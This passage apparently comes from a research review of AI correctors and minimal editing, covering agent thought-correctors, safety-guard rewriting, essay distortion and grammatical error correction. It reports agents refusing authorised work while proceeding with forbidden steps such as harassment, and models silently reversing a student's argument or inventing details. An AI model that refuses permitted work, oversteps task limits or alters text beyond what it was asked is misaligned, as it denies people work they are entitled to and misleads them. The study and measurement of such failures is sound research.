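The figures for harmless tasks are weaker evidence, because there were only 39 tasks per agent. MirrorGuard refused 12 of the 234 tasks and the general model refused 19, 11 of them with one agent, GPT-4.1. Without that agent, the general model refused slightly fewer tasks than MirrorGuard. MirrorGuard's advantage over blocking, which refused 52, is much clearer. The researchers counted refusals because the agents completed so few of these tasks even without a defence (about 4% for one agent) that success rates would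 have meant little. Refusal rates don't show whether safe thoughts came back word for word, or whether small changes to them caused agents to make mistakes.

### Telling authorised work from forbidden work

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates how risky a task looks from whether the agent is allowed to do it. The test has 1,000 families of four tasks, and the tasks in each family share the same tools and workflow. One task is plainly harmless and one is plainly harmful. A third looks risky but is authorised, as when a company's policy requires an agent to erase old customer records. The fourth looks routine but is forbidden, as when tidying a shared folder would destroy another team's files. (Both examples are simplified.) An agent that judges only by how risky a task looks will get the last two wrong.

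Most current agents tend to be too cautious. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden step in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A corrector that only made agents more careful could barely improve the first rate and could lower the second.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained a corrector, based on Qwen3-14B, both to redirect thoughts that lead towards a forbidden step and to turn needless refusals back into work on the task. Its training examples also include thoughts that were already safe and useful, which it should preserve. Each target makes the smallest correction that changes the verdict and keeps the rest of the agent's plan, so the corrector adapts to each draft through minimal edits rather than by writing a new plan.

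With the corrector, all ten agents completed more of the authorised tasks that looked risky, with an average gain of 18.2 percentage points. They also avoided forbidden steps in routine-looking tasks more often, by 5.4 points on average, though two agents did very slightly worse. In one matched pair of tasks, an agent without the corrector refused an authorised publication but complied with a routine-looking request that amounted to harassing somebody. With the corrector, the same agent went ahead with the publication and stopped the harassment.

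They also compared the trained corrector with the same plug-in before training, with GuardAgent and with the released version of Think Twice. Each cell below gives the share of risky-looking authorised tasks completed, then the share of routine-looking forbidden tasks in which the agent stayed safe.

| Agent | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Think Twice | GuardAgent (blocking) | Trained corrector |
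|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 18.2 / 99.9 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 36.4 / 98.9 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 26.0 / 94.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 26.8 / 91.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

The GPT-5.5 row is the most useful for judging whether a weak model can correct a strong one. The untrained corrector, a far less capable model with 14 billion parameters, made the agent more willing to work but also less cautious on forbidden tasks, where the share that went wrong rose from 0.5% to 12.4%. After training, the same kind of corrector doubled the completion of authorised tasks and left safety on forbidden ones unchanged. Zhang and Shrestha's weak reviewers had no such training, so their results may understate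 what a weak corrector can do once it has learned when to leave a draft alone.

Blocking gave the highest safety for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and it is simpler to reason about, since a blocked action can't do harm. But a block can't restart a task that the agent has wrongly refused, and blocking reduced completion by more than ten points with GPT-5.5 and Nemotron. That loss may be acceptable where a single forbidden step would be disastrous, but in most office work it would make the agent close to useless.

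With GPT-5.5, the trained corrector lowered the agent's safety score across all four kinds of task from 99.4% to 95.5%. Since the score on routine-looking forbidden tasks did not change, the scores on the other three kinds must have fallen by about five points on average. A corrector that teaches an over-cautious agent to proceed will sometimes get it to proceed too far, and the headline averages do not show this.

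The gains may well be smaller elsewhere. The training and test tasks came from different families but were built on the same principle, so the corrector had been trained on the kind of contrast that the test measures. Models also did most of the scoring. Their helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were within one point of human scores in 91.0% of comparisons, but a task passes at 2, so a one-point difference can turn a failure into a success. Even with the trained corrector, GPT-5.5 failed to complete more than 40% of the authorised tasks.

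### Replacing only the risky words

The agent correctors write the thought out again, even when they change little. Another technique finds the words that make a text look unsafe, hides them and fills the gaps. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with LLaDA-Guard, a model mainly meant to detect unsafe text. The paper applies the technique to users' requests, not to models' answers, but the same procedure could edit a draft.

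LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion model, which means that it learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To classify a text x, it compares how well the text fits each of two labels:

s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

A positive score means the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. To find the risky words, the system hides each word in turn and measures how much the score changes. It then masks the words with the greatest effect and fills the gaps as if the text were safe. A second model, Qwen3Guard, classifies the result. If the text is still classified as unsafe, the system masks more words, up to a fixed limit.

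On average this turned 60.7% of unsafe prompts into prompts that the judge accepted. The unmasked words stay unchanged, so this is about as close as a corrector can get to guaranteeing a small edit. But a small edit can still change the meaning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The system changes "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". Only three of the 11 words differ, for a word-level preservation score of 0.73, yet the new request has almost nothing to do with the old one. A novelist who typed the first prompt would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked, probably without learning why.

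Refilling could work well on the mould page if it replaced "ammonia" with "water". But it might put in another cleaning product that reacts with bleach, because the model picks words only by how likely they are in safe-looking text. If the judge missed the mistake, the conversion rate would count it as a success. For an error in a single word, a short deletion or a warning seems safer than a guess at the missing word. If the harmful idea runs through a whole paragraph, hiding a few words leaves the paragraph's structure in place, and the model has to fill the gaps so that it makes sense.

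Any of these methods can also fail before editing starts if the detector mistakes a harmless text for a harmful one. Lek and colleagues tested detectors on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard classified 87.9% of them correctly, and WildGuard, another leading detector, 77.0%. Llama Guard 3 reached 94.8% but was worse overall at telling safe from unsafe text on the main benchmarks. A corrector that used WildGuard to pick its drafts would have tried to correct nearly a quarter of these harmless texts.

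## Does rewriting damage what was already right?

Rewriting a sound draft can improve little except its style, and any change to its content is a loss. Two groups of researchers measured such losses in 2026, one in student essays and the other in working documents that models edited repeatedly.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the revisions show how the students changed their own text without a model's help.

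Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. They used five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal editing, grammar correction, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding it. They measured the distance between the embeddings of each draft and its revisions.

The students' revisions moved short distances in different directions, while the models' moved further and mostly in the same direction, to a region where no human essay lay. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the word frequencies of two texts and is zero if the frequencies are identical. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students' revisions but averaged 0.57 to 0.62 for the three models under the "minimal" instruction. Under that instruction, the models also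 used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter meaning even when told to edit minimally, but their prompts don't support this. The "minimal" prompt reads, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That limits the essay's length but not the amount of change, so a model could replace every sentence and still comply. With Claude Haiku, this prompt led to more new vocabulary than the general revision prompt, which averaged 0.476.

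The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a better test of minimal editing, and it produced much smaller shifts. Without the expert's comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's shift was 0.039 with the grammar prompt and 0.347 with the "minimal" prompt. GPT-5-mini's shifts were 0.051 and 0.240.

Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift under the grammar prompt (GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.013 to 0.042, measured with a second embedding model). A larger shift was to be expected, because the comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. They conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar, so some of the change that Abdulhai and colleagues count as distortion may have come from the model following the expert's advice.

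### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

The grammar prompt still did not protect the author's meaning. One student concluded that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The grammar was correct, but Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the statement that America is not ready, so the sentence no longer makes sense. It then added that this holds only until the cars can be introduced efficiently enough "to truly reap their advantages", which replaces the student's doubt about whether the cars are worth having with the question of when to introduce them.

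Embeddings tend to miss errors of this kind, while a more formal style could shift an embedding a lot without changing any claims. The average shifts are therefore weak evidence of how often the models changed an author's meaning, and Abdulhai and colleagues do not count reversed conclusions.

Another essay shows how the damage varied with the instruction. The student began with a real accident, in which a roommate's friends swerved on a slippery road and hit a tree on their way to a birthday celebration. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini made the road icy and blamed the crash partly on "impaired driving judgment", which the student never alleged. Under the "minimal" prompt, it kept the causes as written but added that the accident "has haunted me". The grammar edit invented nothing about the accident, but it went beyond grammar later in the essay by weakening the student's claim that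 self-driving cars would be electric to "if self-driving cars are electric", which is more careful.

The student's own revision of this essay changed the argument far more, adding a thesis against self-driving cars and a new paragraph about lost jobs. The human revisions are therefore a poor standard for faithful editing, since the writers were free to change their minds. A corrector should not change the writer's argument, and its user may not know if it does.

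### What writers accept

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 participants access to GPT-4o-mini and had the other 45 write without it. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

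The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other group was with theirs.

The model may not have caused the neutrality of the essays. Access to it was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion about money may have let it write more. Much of the text was also written from scratch, so there was no draft to preserve. The finding about satisfaction is more relevant to correctors. If writers can be satisfied with a text even when they notice it no longer sounds like them, their approval is weak evidence that a correction preserved what they wrote.

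### Twenty edits in a row

DELEGATE-52, the test for which Laban and colleagues wrote their 52 parsers, measures preservation without relying on anyone's opinion. One of its documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. A model must split the ledger into one file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it must merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Any difference the parser then finds between the merged ledger and the original is damage.

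Laban and colleagues call this a round trip, and they ran ten in a row on each document, or 20 interactions. They tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents, mostly of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, from 52 fields of work including crystallography, music notation and cookery. Each model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unneeded documents, as it might in an office.

The method needs no model answers, but it can't tell which half of a round trip caused an error.

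The table gives the percentage of content that survived, for five of the models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were the best models in the test, and they lost 25% of the content on average. The average loss over all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have missed some large differences. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had kept almost the same amount after one round trip (91.5% and 91.1%), but after ten round trips, Kimi K2.5 had kept 64.1% and GPT-5 only 48.3%.

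If every round trip preserved the same share *r* of the content, *n* of them would preserve *r*^*n*. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% on the first, which predicts

0.943^10 ≈ 0.56

after ten. It actually kept 71.5%, so the damage slowed down. One reason is that most documents had fewer than ten different tasks, and later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated a single task ten times and 67% when the tasks varied. New kinds of edit seem to do most of the harm.

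The losses slowed but did not stop when Laban and colleagues continued to 100 interactions, by which point GPT-5.4 was down to 59%. Losses were also greater in longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 had kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but 60% of those of about 10,000.

### Why the errors are few but large

Individual documents tended to come through nearly intact or to lose a large piece at once, rather than eroding slowly as these averages suggest. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a single round trip that loses at least ten points. Such failures account for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure in 20 interactions.

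If each copied token had the same small chance of going wrong, the damage would have been spread much more evenly, so something else must cause most of it. Laban and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the differences between tasks offer a clue. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, scores were lower when a task involved splitting and merging files or sorting entries into classes, and higher when it involved local changes to strings of text. The correlations are weak (below 0.1), but they make sense. A model that leaves out one file when merging the ledger loses every expense in that file, and a model that gets a category wrong may misplace dozens of entries. Tasks that combined several operations were also harder, with average scores falling from 94.0% for one operation to 82.6% for five.

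Stronger models also made errors that are harder to notice. In GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, 70–73% of the loss was missing content, which a user might spot because the document gets shorter. In the Claude 4.6 models, missing content made up only 22–27% of the loss, and the rest was content that remained in the document but was wrong.

Most models did well only in Python, where 17 of the 19 preserved the programs. Laban and colleagues relate this to training, since a computer can check whether a program works and developers can reward a model for getting it right. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.2 preserved repetitive and highly structured documents slightly better than ordinary prose. These results offer little reassurance to anyone building an oversight model, because most of the answers it corrects will be prose.

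### Tools that did not help

Laban and colleagues found that four models preserved less of the content after 20 interactions when they had tools than when they didn't. The tools let the models read, write and delete files and run Python programs, so they could have limited the damage by changing only the part that needed changing.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
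| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

This happened even though the tools gave the models an advantage by letting them leave irrelevant documents unopened. Without tools, they had to read every document.

Laban and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models using tools had to read two to five times as many tokens, and models become less accurate as their input grows. The tasks also required understanding the documents, so a short program could seldom complete them. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in only 10%. Otherwise, they mostly wrote out the files directly.

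But the experiment hardly tested targeted editing. The models had no find-and-replace tool, and the tool for writing a file replaced all of it. A model could make a small change only by writing a program. Otherwise it had to retype the whole file, just as it did without tools. A better editing tool would have helped little anyway, because the tasks required large changes. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, moves every entry.

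In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026), Microsoft Research calls its DELEGATE-52 benchmark a stress test and warns against treating the benchmark's simple tools as representative of commercial systems. It argues that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialised software, but doesn't measure how much this helps.

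### When a small patch is possible

A patch protects the rest of the document when the fault is local. *PatchWrite* (2026) compares one-line patches with whole-section rewrites in scientific manuscripts. The patches scored 1.00 and the rewrites 0.00 on how much of the other material survived. Readers compared 16 pairs of the resulting documents and preferred the patched one every time when the facts had to stay fixed, although both versions had repaired the fault. However, this stress test supplied the fixes ready-made, so it doesn't show whether a model would have found them.

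Patches can also go to the wrong place. A search-and-replace edit identifies its target by quoting it, which fails if the same words occur twice. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports that this happened in 11 of 97 edits, even though every edit was correct to begin with. Patches that used line numbers had no such failures.

A patch also doesn't update the statements that depend on the one it changes. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests this by changing one fact in a scientific manuscript and checking whether a model revises everything that follows from it. Find-and-replace would miss statements that repeat the old fact in other words or only imply it. The best of five systems updated 70.5% of these statements, and the worst updated 14.8%. In the itinerary with the wrong arrival day, a corrector with this problem would fix the flight but leave some of the bookings a day early.

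Software outside the model can also enforce limits on its edits. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts a user's request into a list of what the model may change, then saves only the exact version that it has previewed. In 144 trials on LaTeX documents, none of the deliberately introduced faults got through. But a false statement in a permitted place would pass, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the edits were factually correct.

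### What a corrector can take from this

All of these models are now out of date. GPT-5.4, the newest in DELEGATE-52, dates from March 2026, and the essay study used small, cheap models. Models have improved quickly between generations. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the content, while the version of GPT-4o in the test, which was 16 months older, kept 14.7%. Current models probably do less damage, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of what they lose.

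Neither study tested pure error correction. The students' drafts needed better arguments as well as better grammar, and the DELEGATE-52 documents had no planted errors for the models to repair. The results therefore show some of the harm from rewriting, with no repairs to weigh against it. In the answer about the Berlin Wall, where only the year is wrong, that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the correction.

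Instructing a model to edit minimally helps somewhat but is not enough. In code, Zhu and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to preserve the original roughly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess edits. Still, the student whose argument Claude Haiku reversed would have been safer with a corrector that could not change grammatical sentences. Even a corrector limited to small patches could have swapped "perks" and "cons".

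When a corrector adapts its changes to the draft, the number of rewrites matters as well as the size of each. Self-Refine can rewrite an answer four times. If each rewrite preserved 95% of what was right, four would preserve about 81%. A corrector that rewrote the answer once and left it unchanged on the other three passes would preserve 95%.

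## Grammatical error correction: can models be held to minimal edits?

Before large language models, grammar correctors usually changed too little. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz explain in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* that developers used to remove error-free sentences from the training data so that their models would edit more. Large language models usually change too much. When Goto and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct CWEB-G, a collection of website text with few errors, only 19.8% of its edits matched the annotators', and the rest counted as needless or wrong.

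### Why a fluent model changes correct text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of ordinary text, most of which comes from fluent writers. A learner's sentence is unlikely by that standard, but so is a clumsy phrase that breaks no rule, so probability alone doesn't separate errors from awkward wording. When the model writes its correction, the draft makes copying more likely, but pretraining still favours more common phrases. Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to this preference and to instruction tuning, which makes models change wording more freely, though they did not test the explanation directly.

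One of Goto and colleagues' examples shows the result. The first column, read downwards, is the learner's sentence.

| Draft | Reference correction | Llama-3.1-8B | Needless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the semester start, | starts | starts | no |
| students can not get away from | get over | **can't** get away from | yes |
| the sunshine, beach, | unchanged | the sunshine, **the** beach, | yes |
| and travelling. | unchanged | **traveling** | yes |
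| (end) | nothing added | **unrelated text** | yes |

Leaving aside the unrelated text, one of the model's four edits matched the reference, so its precision is 25%. It made one of the two reference edits, so its recall is 50%. But the edit it missed is debatable, because "get away from" is grammatical and means something different from "get over".

### Training on sentences that need no correction

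Staruch and colleagues reversed the old practice by adding error-free sentences. For each training pair, such as "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat", they made a second pair with the corrected sentence as both input and target. They then fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on different mixtures of these pairs and tested it on the development set of BEA-2019, a benchmark made mostly of learners' essays.

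| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Original mixture (about a third error-free) | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| With the added pairs (about 60% error-free) | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain came from keeping the error-free sentences that developers used to throw away. The order of training also mattered. In a second experiment, the model saw all the faulty sentences of the last dataset before the correct ones, so it learned to make corrections first and then when to leave a sentence alone. The learning rate in that last stage controlled how cautious the model became. At the best setting, precision was 73.5% and recall 50.1%. With a learning rate two-thirds higher, precision rose to 78.9% but recall fell to 31.8%. A developer would have to tune the learning rate again for every new model or dataset.

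Cleaner data helped much less. Staruch and colleagues had a larger model remove stray spaces from the reference corrections, and the model also fixed errors that the annotators had overlooked. Gemma 2 scored 66.3 when trained on the repaired references and 66.5 when trained on the originals. Two smaller models gained up to one point.

Liang and colleagues' edit-wise preference optimisation (EPO, 2025) changes the training signal instead of the data. Preference training shows a model a better and a worse correction of the same sentence and raises the probability of the better one. The two corrections share most of their words, so the few that differ have little influence on the training signal. EPO gives the edited words more weight. This addresses the same problem *HelpSteer3*'s developers had when their editor learned to copy faulty drafts.

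Goto and colleagues measured 75.8% precision, 64.9% recall and an F0.5 of 73.3 on the BEA-2019 test set for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with EPO. Another group fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way and got 72.3%, 67.4% and 71.2, as cited by Park, Do and Lee in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*. The two groups may have used different training data, so the two-point difference in F0.5 is only a rough estimate of what EPO adds. Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, also give edited words more weight, but inside a learned reward model, which they found works significantly better than rule-based rewards.

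### Voting on edits

Goto and colleagues' method needs no training. The model corrects the same sentence k times with some randomness, and a program lists the edits in each version. The program applies an edit to the draft only if at least τ of the k versions contain it, where τ is a chosen threshold. The reasoning is that real corrections should recur more often than stylistic changes, because there are few ways to fix a wrong verb and many ways to polish a sentence.

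Suppose a model returns five corrections of "After many years he still dream to become a super hero":

- After many years, he still dreams of becoming a superhero.
- After many years he still dreams of becoming a super hero.
- After all these years, he still dreams of becoming a superhero.
- Even after many years, he still dreams to become a super hero.
- After many years, he still dreams to become a hero.

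| Edit | Votes |
|---|---|
| "dream" to "dreams" | 5 |
| comma after "years" | 4 |
| "to" to "of" | 3 |
| "become" to "becoming" | 3 |
| "super hero" to "superhero" | 2 |
| "many" to "all these" | 1 |
| "After" to "Even after" | 1 |
| "super hero" to "hero" | 1 |

With a threshold of three, the result is "After many years, he still dreams of becoming a super hero", which is the reference correction. None of the five versions matched it exactly, so no method that picks a single version could have produced it. A threshold of two allows "superhero", and a threshold of four leaves "dreams to become" uncorrected.

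Counting edits separately can produce errors, because some edits only work together. If the fourth version had said "dreams of being", the change from "to" to "of" would have had four votes, but the change to "becoming" would still have had three. A threshold of four would then produce "he still dreams of become", which no version contained.

Voting over edits from eight versions, with a threshold of seven, raised Qwen3-8B's precision on the BEA-2019 test set from 54.8% to 73.8%, lowered recall from 62.9% to 53.7%, and raised F0.5 from 56.3 to 68.7. Much of the F0.5 gain didn't depend on voting. Choosing the version most similar to the others raised F0.5 to 66.2, perhaps because it avoided versions with unrelated text. With Gemma 2, choosing a version this way didn't improve F0.5, but voting raised it from 59.5 to 64.0.

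Voting is better at removing unnecessary edits that a model makes occasionally than those it makes repeatedly. In the sentence about the semester, the contraction, the extra "the" and the American spelling each appeared in at least four of the eight versions and disappeared only at a threshold of seven. Using several different models might not help much either. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, found that language models' correction patterns are very similar across error types, with a correlation of 0.947.

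The method also works better on some texts than others. On JFLEG, where the references allow fluency edits, the best threshold was three or lower. On a set of German essays that needed many corrections, voting lowered Qwen3-8B's F0.5 from 55.5 to 48.7. On CWEB-G, where the text is nearly correct, voting raised the same model's precision only from 36.0% to 42.0%, so most of its edits still had no match in the references.

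### Better prompts and larger batches

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub tried to get the same restraint from prompts alone. With a plain request to fix errors, Qwen3-8B reached 45.3% precision and 46.9% recall on the BEA-2019 development set. An instruction to make minimal edits and not paraphrase raised precision to 56.4% but lowered recall to 27.6%, so F0.5 rose by only one point, to 46.7. Eight worked examples raised F0.5 to 49.0. A list of 25 permitted error types helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not the other five models.

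They then put several unrelated sentences in each request. They expected this only to save time and money, but the models also edited less. With batches of five, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, recall from 29.7% to 30.2%, and F0.5 from 48.6 to 50.7.

Larger batches made the models too cautious. The share of sentences that Qwen3-8B left unchanged rose from 43.8% when it received them one at a time to 80.7% in batches of 120. According to Staruch and colleagues, only about 33% of these sentences were free of errors, so in the largest batches the model must have left at least seven in ten of the faulty ones unchanged. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the unchanged share rose from 33.8% to 50.5%, so it skipped at least a quarter of the faulty sentences. F0.5 hardly changed for the strongest models because the gain in precision roughly offset the loss of recall in the score.

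Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that a model has limited attention to divide among the sentences and directs it to the clearest errors. They did not look inside any model to check this.

The largest late gain came from rewriting the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 examined a model's mistakes, proposed one change to the prompt at a time and kept only the changes that raised F0.5. After about a hundred candidates, the prompt for Google's models listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and gave five examples, including one that needed no edit. This prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's F0.5 on the test set from 72.9 to 78.3. Staruch and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 78.7. The same prompt reduced Qwen3-8B's recall to 6.8% on the development set, so it is not a general method for minimal editing.

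The next table gives precision, recall and F0.5 for each remedy. The first row uses the development set, where scores are about ten points lower than on the test set.

| Remedy | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free training pairs | Gemma 2 (9B) | 60.7 / 58.8 / 60.3 | 71.4 / 53.4 / 66.9 |
| EPO instead of ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 2 (7B) | 72.3 / 67.4 / 71.2 | 75.8 / 64.9 / 73.3 |
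| Majority vote | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 / 62.9 / 56.3 | 73.8 / 53.7 / 68.7 |
| Prompt and batches of 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 / 74 / 56.5 | 82.3 / 66 / 78.3 |

The recall figures for Gemini are approximate values calculated from the other two scores. All four remedies raise precision and lower recall, and combining them may add little. When Goto and colleagues applied voting to the EPO model, F0.5 rose by 1.3 points on BEA-2019 and fell slightly on CWEB-G.

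### Overcorrecting on purpose

Park, Do and Lee propose letting a language model overcorrect, then having a smaller, more conservative model undo the needless changes. This method, which they call PoCO (post-correction via overcorrection), is meant to catch errors that the small model would miss on its own.

In the first step, the prompt tells GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and omits the usual request to preserve the sentence structure. In the second, a 770-million-parameter T5 model takes both the draft and the overcorrected sentence and writes the final one. It trains on two targets for each sentence, the human reference and what Park and colleagues call the recovered target. The recovered target keeps GPT-3.5's edits where they match the reference and restores the draft everywhere else. For the sentence about the semester, it would keep "starts" and undo the contraction, the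 extra article and the new spelling. The human reference would also teach the model to change "away from" to "over", a correction GPT-3.5 missed.

| BEA-2019 test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After overcorrection | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| T5 trained on human references | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| T5 trained on recovered targets | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| T5 trained on both | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

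Training on both targets removed most of the unmatched edits and lowered recall by only 1.6 points. When Park and colleagues left out the overcorrection step, recall was lower for missing, wrong and unnecessary words.

General language models couldn't reliably remove unnecessary edits from an overcorrected text. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo the draft, the overcorrected version and a cautious version by T5, with the differences marked, and asked for the best correction. Recall rose but precision fell, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the smaller model. Both models are old, but the result suggests that a second model is poor at checking the first one's rewrite unless it has learned to undo changes.

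PoCO can therefore combine free rewriting with minimal editing by having one model propose changes freely and another select which to keep. A more knowledgeable model can propose the changes, while the selection can be left to a small model that takes little compute to train. This should work when each change can be accepted or rejected separately, as with most grammar edits. It would not help much with the essay on why Einstein failed mathematics, because restoring parts of the draft would bring back the error.

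Even grammar correction does not require two steps. Staruch and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model, which corrects in a single pass, reached a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 68.9% on the same test set, both higher than PoCO's. Prompting GPT-3.5 to overcorrect also raised its recall on the development set by only about three points, from 51.7% to 54.8%.

### Tags, cursors and full rewrites

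Another possible remedy is to have the model tag words instead of retyping the sentence. GECToR (Omelianchuk et al., 2020) gives each word a tag such as keep, delete, replace with a certain word, add a certain word after it, or change the verb form. Developers could also add a fixed bonus to the probability of "keep", so that the model changed a word only when another tag clearly outscored it.

According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), models that generate edits sometimes failed at fluency edits that span several words. These models still suit text with few errors. Goto and colleagues trained GECToR, an edit-based model, with 0.4 billion parameters, and on CWEB-G it had a higher F0.5 (46.9) than any of the language models they tested, with or without voting. It had 56.1% precision and 28.3% recall. A T5 model that wrote out full sentences had 45.0% precision and 47.4%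 recall, for an F0.5 of 45.4.

Diab's *Reviser* allows a closer comparison because the cursor model and the rewriter were trained on the same examples, though they started from different weights. The cursor model can leave a draft alone by stopping immediately, whereas the rewriter has to copy every word, so one would expect the cursor model to change less.

| | Rewriter, 100M | Cursor, 100M | Rewriter, 300M | Cursor, 300M |
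|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5, grammar | 35.7 | 26.6 | 39.8 | 32.3 |
| F0.5, fluency | 10.4 | 28.3 | 18.7 | 30.6 |
| Corrected text left unchanged (CoEdIT) | 41% | 31% | 48% | 33% |
| Corrected text left unchanged (IteraTeR) | 30% | 5% | 26% | 4% |

The cursor model was better at fluency edits and needed a third as many decoding steps, but it was worse at grammar. It was also worse at leaving text alone when Diab gave both models the human-corrected version as input. Each input still came with an instruction to edit, so the models may have made some of the changes to follow the instruction rather than because they tend to overcorrect. The fluency result rests on only 88 sentences, and models of 100 and 300 million parameters are tiny by current standards. Still, making copying easy is evidently not enough for a model to learn when to copy.

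### How much of the overcorrection is real?

Even the best systems in these comparisons have a precision of about 82%, so nearly one edit in five matches no reference. Some of these edits damage the sentence. Others fix an error that the annotators missed, correct a known error in a different way, or improve a phrase that was already grammatical. F0.5 penalizes them all equally, although only needless damage and improvements to already grammatical phrases count as overcorrection.

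Errors that annotators missed are fairly common. Staruch and colleagues checked the 284 development references in which their larger model had changed more than spacing, and found that about 81% of the changes were necessary. One reference still contained the phrase "a cafe and and I drank a drink". They estimate that at least 5% of the references contain such errors. A corrector that fixes one of these errors gets a lower precision score.

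Alternative corrections are a larger problem. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, cite an estimate that even short sentences have more than a thousand valid corrections on average, while most datasets record one or two. Labib and colleagues report that 73.76% of the GPT-4o corrections that differed from the references were at least as good as the references. If that is right, most of the GPT-4o corrections counted as errors were not errors. But a language model judged the corrections, and it may share GPT-4o's bias toward fluent text. A correction can also be valid without being minimal, like the change from "many years" to "all these years".

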